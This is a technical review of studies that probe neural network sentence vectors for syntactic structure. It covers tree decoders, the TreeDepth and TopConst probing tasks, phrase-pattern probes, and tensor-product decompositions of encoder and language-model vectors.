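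Errors in attaching prepositional phrases, a classic difficulty for parsers, rose only from 0.24 to 0.35 per sentence. So on short sentences, the translation vector seems to preserve the nesting rather well but lose detail about individual words. This is consistent with the decoder having to predict each word's tag without access to the word. Shi and colleagues concluded that the vectors encode a lot of syntax but miss such details.

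### The puzzle of the copying network

The copying network reproduced its input almost perfectly, with a BLEU score (a measure of shared runs of words) of 89 out of 100. Rare words may account for some of the errors, because the encoder had a vocabulary of 200,000 words and the decoder only 40,000. One could use the copying decoder to recover the sentence from its vector and then run the Charniak-Johnson parser on the result. This should give good trees for well-copied sentences, since the parser has an F1 of 92 on clean text. Yet a decoder trained to produce the tree directly from the same vector did much worse than one trained on the vector of a mediocre translation system.

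Shi and colleagues raised this point themselves and answered that they wanted to know whether the vectors form "a more syntactically-related manifold" (a manifold is a smooth surface curving through the high-dimensional space). In such an arrangement, one would expect sentences with similar trees to have nearby vectors. Decoding the words first and parsing them afterwards destroys the arrangement, so that method can't test for it.

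This is reasonable as a claim about how easily the tree can be read from the vector, but it would be wrong as a claim about whether the information is there. Parsing adds no information about the sentence, so whatever the two-step route gets right was already in the vector. The copying vector may even contain more about the tree than the translation vector does, since a translation vector can omit which of two synonyms the English sentence used. The F1 scores therefore can't rank the encoders by how much information their vectors contain. The same problem arises for current language models, since *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) describes decoders that rebuild a sentence from the model's vector for the sentence's final full stop.

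The number of leaves illustrates the difference between information being present in the vector and a decoder being able to read it. For a network to copy this well, its sentence vector must contain accurate information about how many words to write. But the tree decoder for the same encoder produced an acceptable tree, which requires the right number of leaves, for only a third of the sentences, so it mostly couldn't recover the length.

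The tree decoder had trouble with the copying encoder's vectors even on its training sentences, so overfitting doesn't explain its worse results with them. Its perplexity, which measures how uncertain it is about the next symbol (1 means certainty), was 1.69 on training sentences and 1.77 on new ones. With the French encoder's vectors, the figures were 1.36 and 1.38.

The order of the output may help explain this. To copy a sentence, a decoder needs only one word at a time, in order, and a vector could hold the words much like the stacks that sequential RAAMs learned to unpack. A tree decoder has to look ahead. The string for "the dog slept" begins `(S (NP DT`, while the string for "the dog that chased the cat slept" begins `(S (NP (NP DT`, because the relative clause needs a larger noun phrase around it. The decoder must therefore know about the clause before it writes `DT`, which is hard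 if words are easy to read from the vector only in sequence. This is a guess, and Shi and colleagues didn't test it.

They also didn't measure the manifold directly, by checking whether sentences with similar trees have nearby vectors. Brunner, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Natural Language Multitasking*, came closer. They started with an autoencoder for sentences and added decoders for translation and for parts of speech. The more decoders a model had, the better its vectors clustered by syntactic similarity. The model still had to reproduce the sentence, so an encoder can apparently rearrange its vectors along syntactic lines without giving up the copying task. (The part-of-speech decoder asks for syntax outright, which makes this less surprising than it would be for translation alone.)

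The test also allowed only one kind of decoder, a two-layer LSTM trained from a random start. The copying decoder followed by a parser is also a decoder, though a longer one, and it can recover the tree from the copying vector. The experiment shows that learning to translate produces vectors from which a single network can learn to extract the tree, and that learning to copy mostly doesn't. It doesn't show whether the translation decoder uses the tree.

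### Do copying encoders always do worse?

Later studies found the same gap with simpler probes. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, trained encoders to translate English into five other languages and to copy English. They froze each encoder and trained small networks to predict the labels of the first, second and third phrases above each word in the parse tree, using the encoder's state after that word. The baseline was the best guess from the current word alone. All five translation encoders beat it on all three tasks. The copying encoder did not beat it consistently, even though its copies were almost perfect, with a BLEU of 99.9.

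*On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) reports that translation encoders also beat copying encoders at predicting the labels of dependency relations, by a margin that grew in the higher layers. But these networks had attention, so the copying decoder could retrieve each word from that word's own state, and the encoder didn't need to record much about the rest of the sentence. This makes the result easier to explain than the 2016 one, and weaker support for the manifold.

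How well a network translates seems to have little effect on how much syntax can be read from its vectors. In Chang and Rafferty's study, BLEU scores for the five foreign languages ranged from 25 to 56, but accuracy on each phrase-label task varied by less than two percent. Shi and colleagues' German system had a BLEU score of 12.6 and their French system 24.6, but the two gave about equally good trees.

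*Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) added a baseline that Shi and colleagues lacked, an untrained LSTM with random weights. Zhang and Bowman probed for parts of speech and for supertags, which are detailed word categories that almost determine the parse. When the probe was trained on all the available data, the untrained encoder came within three points of the best trained one on parts of speech and within eight on supertags. With 1 percent of that data, it scored below every trained encoder.

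Their explanation was that random states preserve the identity of neighbouring words, and that a probe with plenty of examples can memorise which combinations of words go with which tags. When they checked, the untrained encoder was the best at recovering neighbouring words. Since the tree decoder of Shi and colleagues had millions of examples, an untrained encoder might have scored respectably there too, perhaps above the copying encoders. The translation encoders would still have beaten the copying encoders, but nobody knows how much of the 80 points an untrained encoder would get.

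Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, included such a baseline in a full-tree test, and their method also avoids the problem of the missing leaves. They trained linear classifiers on the frozen vectors of neighbouring word pairs from RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. For each pair, the classifiers predicted the label of the smallest phrase containing both words, how its depth compares with that of the previous pair, and whether the first word is a phrase by itself. These predictions are enough to assemble a tree that includes every word. The F1 was 82.6, against 51.4 for a network with random weights.

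Arps and colleagues also replaced a third or two thirds of the words with others that occur in the same grammatical contexts, to check that the classifiers weren't relying on meaning. This produced nonsense such as "Mr. Vinken is growth without Elsevier Hills", but the scores fell only moderately. However, these classifiers used a separate vector for every word, so the tree never had to fit into a single vector.

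## Classifying sentence vectors by tree depth and top constituents

A classifier that predicts one property of a tree needs far fewer training examples than a decoder that outputs the whole tree. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues built ten tests of this kind in *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) and ran them on three encoder designs, each trained in several ways. Researchers still use the benchmark, although the encoders first tested on it are now outdated.

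### Ten questions about a sentence

In every test, the classifier receives only one sentence's vector. Two tests concern the surface of the sentence: its length and which of 1,000 chosen words it contains. Three concern syntax: how deep the parse tree is (TreeDepth), which phrases come directly below the sentence node (TopConst), and whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The other five cover the tense of the main verb, whether its subject is singular or plural, whether its object is singular or plural, whether a noun or verb has been replaced with an odd word, and whether the order of two joined clauses has been reversed.

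The sentences come from a collection of books and have 5 to 28 words. Each task uses 100,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Shi and colleagues used linear classifiers. Conneau and colleagues wanted enough data to train classifiers with a hidden layer, in case the vectors store a property in a form that a linear classifier can't detect. The hidden layer helped more with depth than with top constituents. With vectors from an English–German translation encoder, it raised accuracy from 46.9 to 52.3 percent on TreeDepth and from 81.0 to 82.2 percent on TopConst.

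A drawback of using more training examples is that the classifier can learn more of the task by itself, as Zhang and Bowman's probes showed. Random-label controls can expose this.

### Separating depth from length

TreeDepth has eight classes, for trees with 5 to 12 levels. Longer sentences usually have deeper trees, so a vector that recorded only length could do well on a random sample. Conneau and colleagues therefore selected sentences in such a way that length no longer predicted depth. One of their examples has 22 tokens but only five levels, because most of its length comes from a flat list ("my past, my fears, and my thoughts"). The selection worked. A linear classifier that knew only the sentence's length was right 18.1 percent of the time, against 17.9 percent for always naming the most common depth. (Eight equally large classes would give 12.5 percent, so the depths can't be as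 evenly balanced as the description of the data says.)

TopConst reuses the 20-class top-constituent test of Shi and colleagues. Its classes are all the same size, so a classifier can't score well by always guessing the most common sequence.

In the word-swap test, half of the sentences have a random pair of adjacent words swapped, as in "What you are doing out there?", so guessing gives 50 percent accuracy.

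### How much training adds

The table shows accuracy in percent. The four encoders are LSTMs that read the sentence in both directions. Each entry in the sentence vector is the largest value that entry takes at any word.

| What the classifier receives | TreeDepth | TopConst | Word swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (most common class) | 17.9 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Sentence length | 18.1 | 9.3 | 50.6 |
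| Unordered list of words | 24.1 | 41.9 | 49.5 |
| Averaged word vectors | 37.1 | 68.1 | 50.8 |
| Untrained encoder | 46.2 | 71.8 | 70.6 |
| Copying encoder | 45.5 | 74.9 | 71.9 |
| English–German translation encoder | 52.3 | 82.2 | 72.1 |
| Parser-trained encoder | 63.8 | 89.6 | 82.1 |
| Estimated ceiling | 84 | 84 | 98 |

Averaging the word vectors discards their order, so the average is useless for detecting swapped words. But a classifier given only the average still picks the right sequence of top constituents out of 20 two-thirds of the time. Conneau and colleagues suggest that the average reveals which kinds of words are present. For example, one class contains questions like "How long before you leave us again?", which must have a question word and often have an auxiliary verb. A classifier can detect such words without information about how the sentence is grouped into phrases.

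The untrained encoder, whose weights are random, scores close to the translation encoder. On TreeDepth, the translation encoder scores 34.4 points higher than always guessing the most common class, and the untrained encoder scores 28.3 points higher, which is 82 percent of the translation encoder's gain. The share is 87 percent on TopConst and 93 percent on word swaps. Learning to translate added about 6 points on TreeDepth, 10 on TopConst and 1.5 on word swaps.

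"Untrained" is slightly misleading, though, because the random network receives word vectors that already contain a lot of information learned from text. The small gain from training also depends on the encoder's design. When the sentence vector is the LSTM's final state, training raises TreeDepth from 28.5 to 42.1 and word swap from 49.8 to 60.6. In a convolutional encoder, it raises TopConst from 47.5 to 81.7. So the untrained baseline has to share the trained encoder's architecture, and a good score from one random network is little evidence of how another will score.

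The classifier could identify a sentence's chosen word from 88.8 percent of the untrained encoder's vectors, but from only 56.0 percent of the translation encoder's. Training made words harder to recover from the vectors and syntax easier, so the two encoders may reach similar scores in different ways. Subtracting one score from the other therefore does not show that training merely added a little to what the untrained encoder had.

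The copying encoder did no better than the untrained one on depth, which fits the poor trees that Shi and colleagues decoded from copying vectors. It did even worse on word content, scoring 17.5 percent, although it had learned to reproduce every word. Conneau and colleagues suspect that its vectors encode the words in a form too complex for their classifier to extract.

### Scoring higher than the correct answers would

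The labels for depth and top constituents come from the Stanford Parser. One of the researchers checked 200 test sentences for depth and 200 for top constituents, and found that the parser was right on 84 percent of each set. The table lists 84 as the ceiling because a classifier that always gave the true answer would disagree with the parser's label on the other 16 percent.

The parser-trained encoder scored 89.6 on TopConst. Even if it matched every correct label, the remaining 5.6 points must come from sentences where the label is wrong, which means that it repeated more than a third of the parser's mistakes. If it matched 95 percent of the correct labels, it must have repeated about 61 percent of the mistakes. It had learned from trees that the same parser produced, so it had every opportunity to pick up the parser's habits. Conneau and colleagues call its high scores probably an artifact.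 (On TreeDepth it stayed 20 points below the ceiling.)

The classifier, like the encoder, can learn any mistake that the parser makes regularly, because it trains on 100,000 of the parser's labels. On the tense test, averaged word vectors scored 89.1 percent, above the ceiling of 85, although their training didn't involve the parser. Chance may explain part of that gap, since a sample of 200 sentences leaves a margin of about five points either way. The ceilings are too rough for fine comparisons near the top of the scale.

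### Many trees behind one answer

A perfect score on these tests would still be far from recovering the tree. In "the dog in the garden chased the cat", the phrase "in the garden" describes the dog, while in "the dog chased the cat in the garden" it gives the location of the chase. Neither test distinguishes these sentences, because both consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase and their trees have the same depth.

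TreeDepth and TopConst together have 8 × 20 = 160 possible answers, so they give at most 7.3 bits of information about a sentence's tree. A 20-word sentence has about 1.8 billion possible binary trees (trees that split every phrase in two), even without phrase labels, so identifying one takes nearly 31 bits. Grammar excludes most of those trees, so the real gap is smaller but still large.

TopConst serves roughly the same purpose as the top-symbol decoder of Purgał and colleagues, but the benchmark has no subtree decoders, so it can't decode the tree below the first split.

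### Newer sentence vectors on the same tests

In *Know Yourself and Know Your Neighbour*, Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2026) ran most of the 2018 tests on more recent vectors, using classifiers with one hidden layer of 100 units. GloVe is an older set of fixed word vectors, while in RoBERTa and Llama a word's vector depends on its context.

| Sentence vector | TreeDepth | TopConst |
|---|---|---|
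| Averaged GloVe | 34.8 | 65.5 |
| SimCSE | 28.9 | 56.7 |
| SBERT | 29.9 | 63.0 |
| Averaged RoBERTa | 42.9 | 75.0 |
| Averaged Llama | 39.9 | 82.2 |
| Llama vectors combined along a parse tree | 49.3 | 87.5 |

Averaged Llama vectors match the 2018 translation encoder on TopConst and score 12 points lower on depth. Llama keeps a separate vector for every word, and averaging them is a crude way to get one vector for the sentence, whereas the translation encoder had to pass everything to its decoder through a single vector. The lower score therefore doesn't show that Llama captures less syntax than a small translation system. Current models are well ahead of Llama, but comparable scores for them are lacking.

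SimCSE and SBERT do worse than averaged GloVe on both tests. Their training pulls together the vectors of sentences with similar meanings. Encoding syntax can interfere with this, because sentences that mean the same, such as an active sentence and its passive version, can have different trees. Conneau and colleagues had found that encoders with higher TopConst scores tended to do worse on several similarity and sentiment datasets, one of which deliberately includes active-passive pairs. *Seeing Syntax* (2024) reports a related pattern in models that connect images with text. CLIP, which is trained only to contrast matching and mismatched pairs, encodes syntax worse than RoBERTa, while FLAVA, which is also trained to fill in missing words, resembles RoBERTa.

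Some of the loss may happen only when the model combines its word vectors. *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations* (2025) probes the individual word vectors inside three sentence-embedding models, including the SBERT model in the table. Linear probes predicted parts of speech and dependency labels almost as well as non-linear ones, so this information is easy to read from the word vectors. The paper concludes that *sentence embeddings* encode most syntax linearly, but probes on single words are not enough to support that.

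The last row of the table shows that an encoder can have access to the tree and still get a low TreeDepth score. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher's encoder receives a parse tree and combines the word vectors along its branches, yet a classifier can recover the depth from the resulting vector only half the time. Of the encoder's six training tasks, regenerating each phrase's text from its vector mattered most. Leaving it out lowered the average score over seven tests by 9 to 10 points, while leaving out all three syntactic tasks lowered it by less than one. This encoder's TopConst score is also above the 84 percent ceiling, although its trees came from a different parser than the Stanford Parser used for the labels. Either the two parsers share many mistakes, the classifier learned the Stanford Parser's tendencies from the labels, or the ceiling is too low.

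The choice of layer also matters. Cheng, Vaidya and Antonello (2026), in *Abstraction Induces the Brain Alignment of Language and Speech Models*, used the 2018 tests as linear probes on every layer of six language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They probed the vector at the last token because it is the only one in these models that can draw on the whole input. They concluded that the models build their more abstract linguistic features in the middle layers. Testing only the final layer may therefore underestimate the linguistic information a model computes in earlier layers.

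The word-swap test measures sensitivity to word order, so a low score doesn't show that a vector lacks other information about the tree. Averaged word vectors, for example, score about 50 percent on word swaps but 68 on TopConst. *On the Interplay between Positional Encodings, Morphological Complexity, and Word Order Flexibility* (2025) applied the word-swap test to models in several languages, some of them trained without position encodings, which mark each word's position for a transformer. For most languages, the models without position encodings scored no better than 50 percent. The paper interprets this as a sign that they learn little syntax, but they may still retain information about the tree that doesn't depend on word order.

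Testing in other languages requires new labels, since a translated sentence can have a different depth or sequence of top constituents. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes translating the English sentences into French and Chinese and then recomputing the labels. Scores in different languages then depend partly on the quality of the translations and the new labels.

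### Finding phrase patterns in a single vector

In *Are there identifiable structural parts in the sentence embedding whole?* (2024), Vivi Nastase and Paola Merlo returned to an encoder-decoder design, but with a smaller target than the full tree. Their sentences consist of a noun phrase, up to two prepositional phrases and a verb phrase, as in "The computers with the program of the experiment are broken." Each noun is singular or plural, and the verb agrees with the subject. This gives 14 patterns: 2 without a prepositional phrase, 4 with one and 8 with two. The 4,004 sentences are spread evenly over the patterns.

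The language model stays frozen. The probe arranges its 768-number sentence vector in a grid of 32 by 24, scans the grid with filters, and compresses the result to just five numbers. A decoder then expands these five into a new 768-number vector ê. The aim is for ê to resemble the vector e⁺ of a *different* sentence with the same pattern more than the vectors e⁻ of seven sentences with other patterns. Apart from a variational term like the one in HVAE, the loss is

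max(0, 1 − score(ê, e⁺) + average score(ê, e⁻)).

The probe never receives the name of a pattern. Passing the input's words through the five numbers wouldn't help much, because the target sentence differs from the input. At test time the probe chooses the candidate closest to ê, and a random choice among the eight would be right 12.5 percent of the time.

*Tracking linguistic information in transformer-based sentence embeddings through targeted sparsification* (Nastase and Merlo, 2024) reports that the probe reached an F1 of 0.997 with vectors from Electra, a 2020 language model. *Blackbird Language Matrices* (Merlo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.959 for English, 0.951 for French, 0.917 for Italian and 0.896 for Romanian, using averaged Electra vectors.

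These figures look close to perfect, but an unordered list of words would also go a long way. In sentences like the example, the number of prepositions gives the number of phrases, and "is" or "are" gives the number of the subject. Counting the plural nouns then settles the rest, except in the four patterns where exactly one of the two later nouns is plural. Each of those has one twin with the same counts. If the seven wrong candidates come from the other 13 patterns at random, the twin is among them 7 times in 13, and the list has to guess. Its expected accuracy is

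1 − (4/14) × (7/13) × (1/2) ≈ 0.92.

The 0.997 score is clearly better than that, so those vectors do seem to record which noun is which. The Italian and Romanian scores are no better than the list's. None of these studies reports a baseline using an untrained encoder or averaged fixed word vectors, which would have shown how much the language model contributes.

Nastase and Merlo interpret the result cautiously. In *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025), they cite their earlier multilingual experiments as evidence that sentence vectors hold clues, such as phrase boundaries and number, from which a probe can assemble the pattern, rather than storing the pattern as an abstract unit.

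They also tried to locate the clues within the vector. They restricted the probe so that each filter output could feed only one of the five numbers, which lowered F1 slightly, from 0.997 to 0.977. Of the 240 filter outputs, 83 behaved the same for all patterns. The differences between patterns appeared mostly in the lower part of the grid, with much of the signal in its bottom two rows, or 48 of the 768 numbers. This shows where one successful probe found its information, but the rest of the vector may contain it too, since an output can be uninformative simply because its filter learned nothing useful. A more direct test would be to remove those 48 numbers and train a new probe on the rest.

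Merlo and colleagues changed the values in the five-number code one at a time. Changing one value made the probe confuse patterns that differ only in whether the second prepositional phrase is singular or plural. Two other values affected the grammatical number of the subject and verb. These changes affect only the probe, so they show how it organises the clues, but not whether the language model relies on them.

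The 2025 study compared three ways of getting a sentence vector from each of four language models: the average over all tokens, the vector of the special marker that opens the input, and the vector of one random token. For BERT and Electra, all three worked well, and the random token's vector beat the opening marker's. One token's vector can thus carry the phrase pattern of the whole sentence, at least when there are only 14 patterns. A probe trained on one kind of vector also worked on the others. This held in Electra even though the average and the marker's vector are almost at right angles to each other, so similarity between whole vectors is evidently a poor guide to whether they share structural information.

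The test failed on a fourth model, DeBERTa. Yet the same DeBERTa vectors did well on the syntactic tasks of FlashHolmes, a large benchmark that uses linear probes. Nastase and Merlo suspect that DeBERTa organises its vectors differently because it handles the content and position of words separately. They took the probe's design from earlier work without adjusting it for each model, so the failure may be due more to the probe than to the vectors.

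## Rebuilding a vector as a sum of symbols bound to positions

The failure on DeBERTa was hard to explain because a probe maps a vector to an answer and reveals little about how the vector is organised. The reverse approach is to write down a formula that turns a sequence or a tree into a vector, then check whether a trained encoder's vectors fit the formula. This tests a hypothesis about how the structure is stored, whereas a probe shows only that a decoder can read it. Most such work uses the tensor product representation as its formula, which Paul Smolensky introduced in 1987.

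### Multiplying symbols by positions

Every symbol has a vector f, and every position has a vector r. (Smolensky called them fillers and roles.) Their tensor product, f ⊗ r, is a grid containing each number in f multiplied by each number in r. The representation of a whole structure is the sum of these grids:

v = f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …

Take the symbols a = (1, 2) and b = (3, 1), with (1, 0) for the first position and (0, 1) for the second. With a bar between the rows of each grid, the string ab becomes

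a ⊗ r₁ + b ⊗ r₂ = (1, 0 | 2, 0) + (0, 3 | 0, 1) = (1, 3 | 2, 1).

Multiplying each row by r₁ and adding up the products gives the symbol in the first position. The first row gives 1 × 1 + 3 × 0 = 1 and the second gives 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2, which together are a. Using r₂ instead gives b. The string ba has a different grid, (3, 1 | 1, 2), but adding the two symbol vectors without positions gives (4, 3) for both strings.

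Now change the second position to (0.6, 0.8). The grid for ab becomes (2.8, 2.4 | 2.6, 0.8), and reading it with r₁ gives (2.8, 2.6) instead of (1, 2). The two position vectors overlap, since r₁ · r₂ = 0.6, so the result is a + 0.6b. The remedy is to read with a dual vector u₁, chosen so that u₁ · r₁ = 1 and u₁ · r₂ = 0. Here u₁ = (1, −0.75), and

2.8 − 0.75 × 2.4 = 1

2.6 − 0.75 × 0.8 = 2,

so a comes back exactly. The other dual vector, (0, 1.25), returns b.

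Dual vectors exist only if the position vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. If each position vector has two numbers, there can therefore be at most two positions.

Legendre, Miyata and Smolensky, in *Distributed Recursive Structure Processing*, extended the method to binary trees with symbols at the leaves. If T has the left subtree p and the right subtree q, then

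e(T) = e(p) ⊗ r₀ + e(q) ⊗ r₁.

For the tree (A (B C)), this gives A ⊗ r₀ + B ⊗ r₀ ⊗ r₁ + C ⊗ r₁ ⊗ r₁. Reading with the dual vector of r₁ removes the A term and the last r₁ from the B and C terms, leaving B ⊗ r₀ + C ⊗ r₁, the vector of the subtree (B C). So the dual vectors are linear subtree decoders that satisfy the reversibility equations exactly, without training.

Building a tree is also a linear operation, so a chain of extractions and constructions can be combined into a single matrix. Legendre and colleagues calculated one matrix that turns the tree of a passive sentence into the tree of its logical form, and another for active sentences. A small circuit chose between them by checking whether the input tree had a passive marker in the right place. The network handled noun phrases of any shape, up to a total depth of 4. Legendre and colleagues derived the weights from the definition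 of the code, whereas Chalmers had trained a network to transform packed sentences.

With three numbers per symbol and two per position vector, encoding trees of depth up to D exactly takes 3(2ᴰ⁺¹ − 1) numbers, which is 93 for depth 4 and 189 for depth 5. Legendre and colleagues suggested that overlapping position vectors could fit deeper trees into fewer numbers, with some loss of accuracy.

### Imitating an encoder and testing the imitation

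Smolensky designed his vectors by hand. In *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018) tested whether trained networks learn similar vectors on their own.

They first trained an encoder and decoder on a task such as copying digits, then froze both. Next they trained a decomposition network to imitate the encoder's vectors. It receives the digits, each labelled with a position under a scheme that the researchers chose, and computes

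v̂ = M · flatten(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ),

where "flatten" writes the grid as one long list and M is a matrix. Training adjusts the symbol vectors, the position vectors and M to bring v̂ as close as possible to the encoder's own vector. Finally, the researchers gave v̂ to the original decoder, with no further training. The substitution accuracy is the share of inputs for which that decoder still produces the whole correct output.

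The decomposition network can't compute much on its own, because it has no non-linear step and no way for one symbol to affect another's contribution. If the positions in the scheme don't match those in the encoder's vectors, the network will usually fail to rebuild them.

Without the matrix M, substitution accuracy never exceeded 0.1 percent in a test on a network that reversed sequences, so the trained vectors fit the formula only after stretching and rotation. The same test showed that linear independence matters. The sequences had up to six positions, and accuracy was 99 percent with six numbers per position vector. It fell to 67 percent with five, 37 with four and 14 with three, even though the digit vectors grew longer at the same time.

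The main experiments used sequences of one to six digits and vectors of 60 numbers. The sequence networks read or wrote digits from left to right, and the bidirectional ones worked in both directions. The tree networks followed a tree built by a fixed rule, which repeatedly joins the smallest digit to its right-hand neighbour, so 3116 becomes (3 ((1 1) 6)).

Three of the six position schemes count digits from the left, from the right, or from both ends. In 3116, the 6 is fourth from the left and first from the right. The fourth scheme identifies a digit by its neighbours, and the fifth by its path from the root of the tree, which for the 6 is right, then right again. The last scheme gives every digit the same position, which leaves a bag of words, an unordered list of symbols.

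The table shows substitution accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs.

| Encoder → decoder, task | From left | From right | Both ends | Neighbours | Tree | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence → sequence, copy | 87.1 | 11.2 | 99.2 | 27.9 | 24.6 | 0.1 |
| Bidirectional → bidirectional, copy | 9.7 | 12.4 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 12.8 | 0.6 |
| Tree → tree, copy | 4.1 | 6.9 | 7.6 | 9.5 | 95.8 | 0.9 |
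| Sequence → tree, copy | 5.3 | 8.6 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 88.1 | 0.9 |
| Tree → sequence, copy | 70.8 | 33.0 | 86.5 | 59.5 | 52.9 | 0.7 |
| Sequence → sequence, reverse | 6.2 | 98.6 | 99.5 | 17.7 | 20.4 | 0.2 |
| Sequence → sequence, sort | 89.5 | 89.5 | 92.3 | 87.8 | 89.0 | 89.2 |

The tree autoencoder's vectors fit only tree positions. The sequence autoencoder's vectors fit positions counted from both ends almost perfectly, but positions counted from the left alone fit nearly as well. Counting from both ends captures everything that counting from the left does, so it would fit well even if the encoder used only positions counted from the left. A good fit therefore shows that a scheme is detailed enough, but the encoder may not use every distinction in it.

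No scheme worked for the bidirectional autoencoder. It also copied only 83 percent of the sequences correctly, so it may have had no consistent method of storing order. Or it may have used a scheme the researchers didn't try.

The mixed pairs are the most relevant to trees. In the fourth row, the encoder reads digits from left to right and never receives the tree, but its decoder is given the tree's shape. Training the two together produced vectors laid out by tree position. When a tree encoder was trained with a sequence decoder, the vectors fit both-ends positions better than tree positions. The decoder therefore shaped the vectors more than the encoder did. Purgał and colleagues also trained string encoders with tree decoders, so the decoders may explain the layout of those vectors too.

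Sorting does not require remembering the order of the input, so the bag of words did almost as well on this task as any other scheme. It had scored near zero on copying and reversing.

### Four sentence encoders and a bag of words

McCoy and colleagues then applied decomposition networks to four existing sentence encoders. InferSent and SPINN had learned to predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Skip-thought had learned to predict neighbouring sentences, and the Stanford sentiment model had learned to rate film reviews. SPINN and the sentiment model combine words along a parse tree.

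These encoders have no decoder to write out the sentence, so the researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors, froze the classifiers, and ran them on the imitations. The table shows the imitation's error, as a percentage of the error on random vectors, and how often the inference-task classifier gave the same answer for the imitation as for the original.

| Encoder | Error: bag of words | Error: tree positions | Same answer: bag of words | Same answer: tree positions |
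|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 19 | 16 | 71 | 77 |
| Skip-thought | 45 | 42 | 37 | 36 |
| Sentiment model | 27 | 17 | 49 | 67 |
| SPINN | 25 | 18 | 58 | 76 |

By this measure, a bag of words already accounted for at least about three quarters of the vectors of every encoder except Skip-thought, which no scheme approximated well. Adding positions made no clear difference on sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tasks.

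McCoy and colleagues describe the benefit of structure on the inference task as modest. That seems right for InferSent, but tree positions raised agreement by 18 points for SPINN. They raised it as much for the sentiment model, but that gain matters less because a classifier using the model's original vectors got only 42 percent of the inference questions right, and guessing among the three answers would get about a third.

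A separate test found more structure. If an encoder counts positions from the left, then the vectors should satisfy

"I see now" − "I see" = "you know now" − "you know",

because both sides reduce to "now" in third position. Under right-to-left positions, adding "now" shifts every other word and the equation fails. McCoy and colleagues built sets of equations that hold only under particular schemes. All four encoders did worst on the set for bags of words. Their vectors evidently contained some information about order, but much of it had little effect on the ordinary tasks.

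The researchers doubted that standard training tasks produce robust structure. A model that ignores word order can score highly on the inference task, so training on it may do little to make an encoder store the order carefully. The digit networks that learned to sort also discarded the order of their input. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the sentence encoders could instead have used an untested position scheme or stored structure in a way that isn't a tensor product.

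### Learning the positions

*Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks* (Soulos, McCoy and colleagues, 2019) introduced a role-learning network, ROLE, that removes the need to guess a scheme. In ROLE, an LSTM reads the input and gives each word a weighted mixture of 50 learned position vectors. Extra loss terms push each mixture towards a single position. The rest of ROLE works like a decomposition network.

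They tested ROLE on a network trained for SCAN, a task that involves turning commands into actions. For example, "jump opposite left" means turn left twice and jump. The network encoded each command as a vector of 100 numbers and got 98.5 percent of the test commands right. When ROLE's approximations replaced these vectors, the network's decoder got 94.8 percent right. The best handmade scheme, which used neighbouring words, reached 44.0 percent, and no other handmade scheme got above 11 percent.

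ROLE's LSTM can process the whole command while choosing positions, so it might do some of the encoder's work. To limit this, Soulos and colleagues had ROLE assign each word exactly one of the 50 positions, then trained an ordinary decomposition network with those labels. Accuracy was still 92.4 percent.

Soulos and colleagues could also explain the labels. Position 30 occurs only with the word "and", and position 17 only in commands containing "after". Most other positions mark a word's place within one half of the command. In "jump left after walk twice", for example, "left" gets position 8 and "twice" gets position 46. Rules they wrote from the training commands correctly predicted every label in 98.7 percent of test commands. The scheme resembles a shallow tree, with a connective at the top and an ordered list of words on each side.

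The formula also makes precise edits possible. To change "run" to "look" in "run left twice after jump opposite right thrice", one subtracts the old term and adds the new one:

v′ = v − M(run ⊗ r₁₁) + M(look ⊗ r₁₁),

with the flattening left out. The decoder then replaced both runs with looks and left the jumps alone. Accuracy stayed high even after several such edits in a row. This is evidence that the decoder uses these components of the vector. But the researchers exchanged only words of the same grammatical category and left "and" and "after" alone, so the edits tested the words more than the shape of the command.

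ROLE revealed little new about the four sentence encoders. Compared with a bag of words, its error was only 7 percent lower for InferSent and slightly higher for Skip-thought. Soulos and colleagues left out Transformers because they keep a separate vector for every token. But they mention that Ganesh Jawahar, Benoît Sagot and Djamé Seddah had decomposed the vector of BERT's opening marker, and that tree positions fit it better than the other hand-designed schemes.

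### Full stops in language models

In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos, Linzen and Smolensky trained decoders to rebuild a sentence from the vector of its final full stop. They did this for seven language models, including Gemma 3 and GPT-OSS, and then replaced the full-stop vector with a decomposition network's approximation of it.

For sentences of varied structure, such as "The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer", positions counted from both ends of the sentence worked much better than tree positions, defined here as a word's chain of dependency relations up to the root. Imitations with both-ends positions even worked better than the real vectors. For GPT-OSS's middle layer, the decoder rebuilt 71 percent of sentences exactly from the model's own vectors and 96 percent from the imitations. The researchers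 conclude that the real vector is a noisy version of the exact sum. The imitations also have an advantage, because the decomposition network receives the correct words and positions and can't lose any of them.

The researchers tested whether both-ends positions had worked best only because the decoder had to write words in order. They trained new decoders to write a constituency tree or a dependency tree from the same full-stop vectors, and both-ends positions still worked best. A decoder that relied on tree positions in the real vectors should have done badly with imitations that contained only the words and their order. The new decoders did well with these imitations, so they had probably learned to recover the word order and parse the sentence themselves. A correct tree from a decoder is therefore weak evidence that the vector is organised as a tree.

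The researchers also tested whether the models combine words and positions systematically or store each pair, such as "scientist as subject", as a separate item. They withheld certain pairs while training the decomposition network, then tested it on inputs that contained them. If each pair were a separate item, the network could do no better than match the leftover words to the leftover positions at random. With five unseen pairs there are 120 possible arrangements, so it would be right less than 1 percent of the time. For three language models it was right 86 to 90 percent of the time, in the runs used to set the strength of a penalty on unnecessary dimensions. Without that penalty it scored zero, apparently because it had learned a separate code for every pair.

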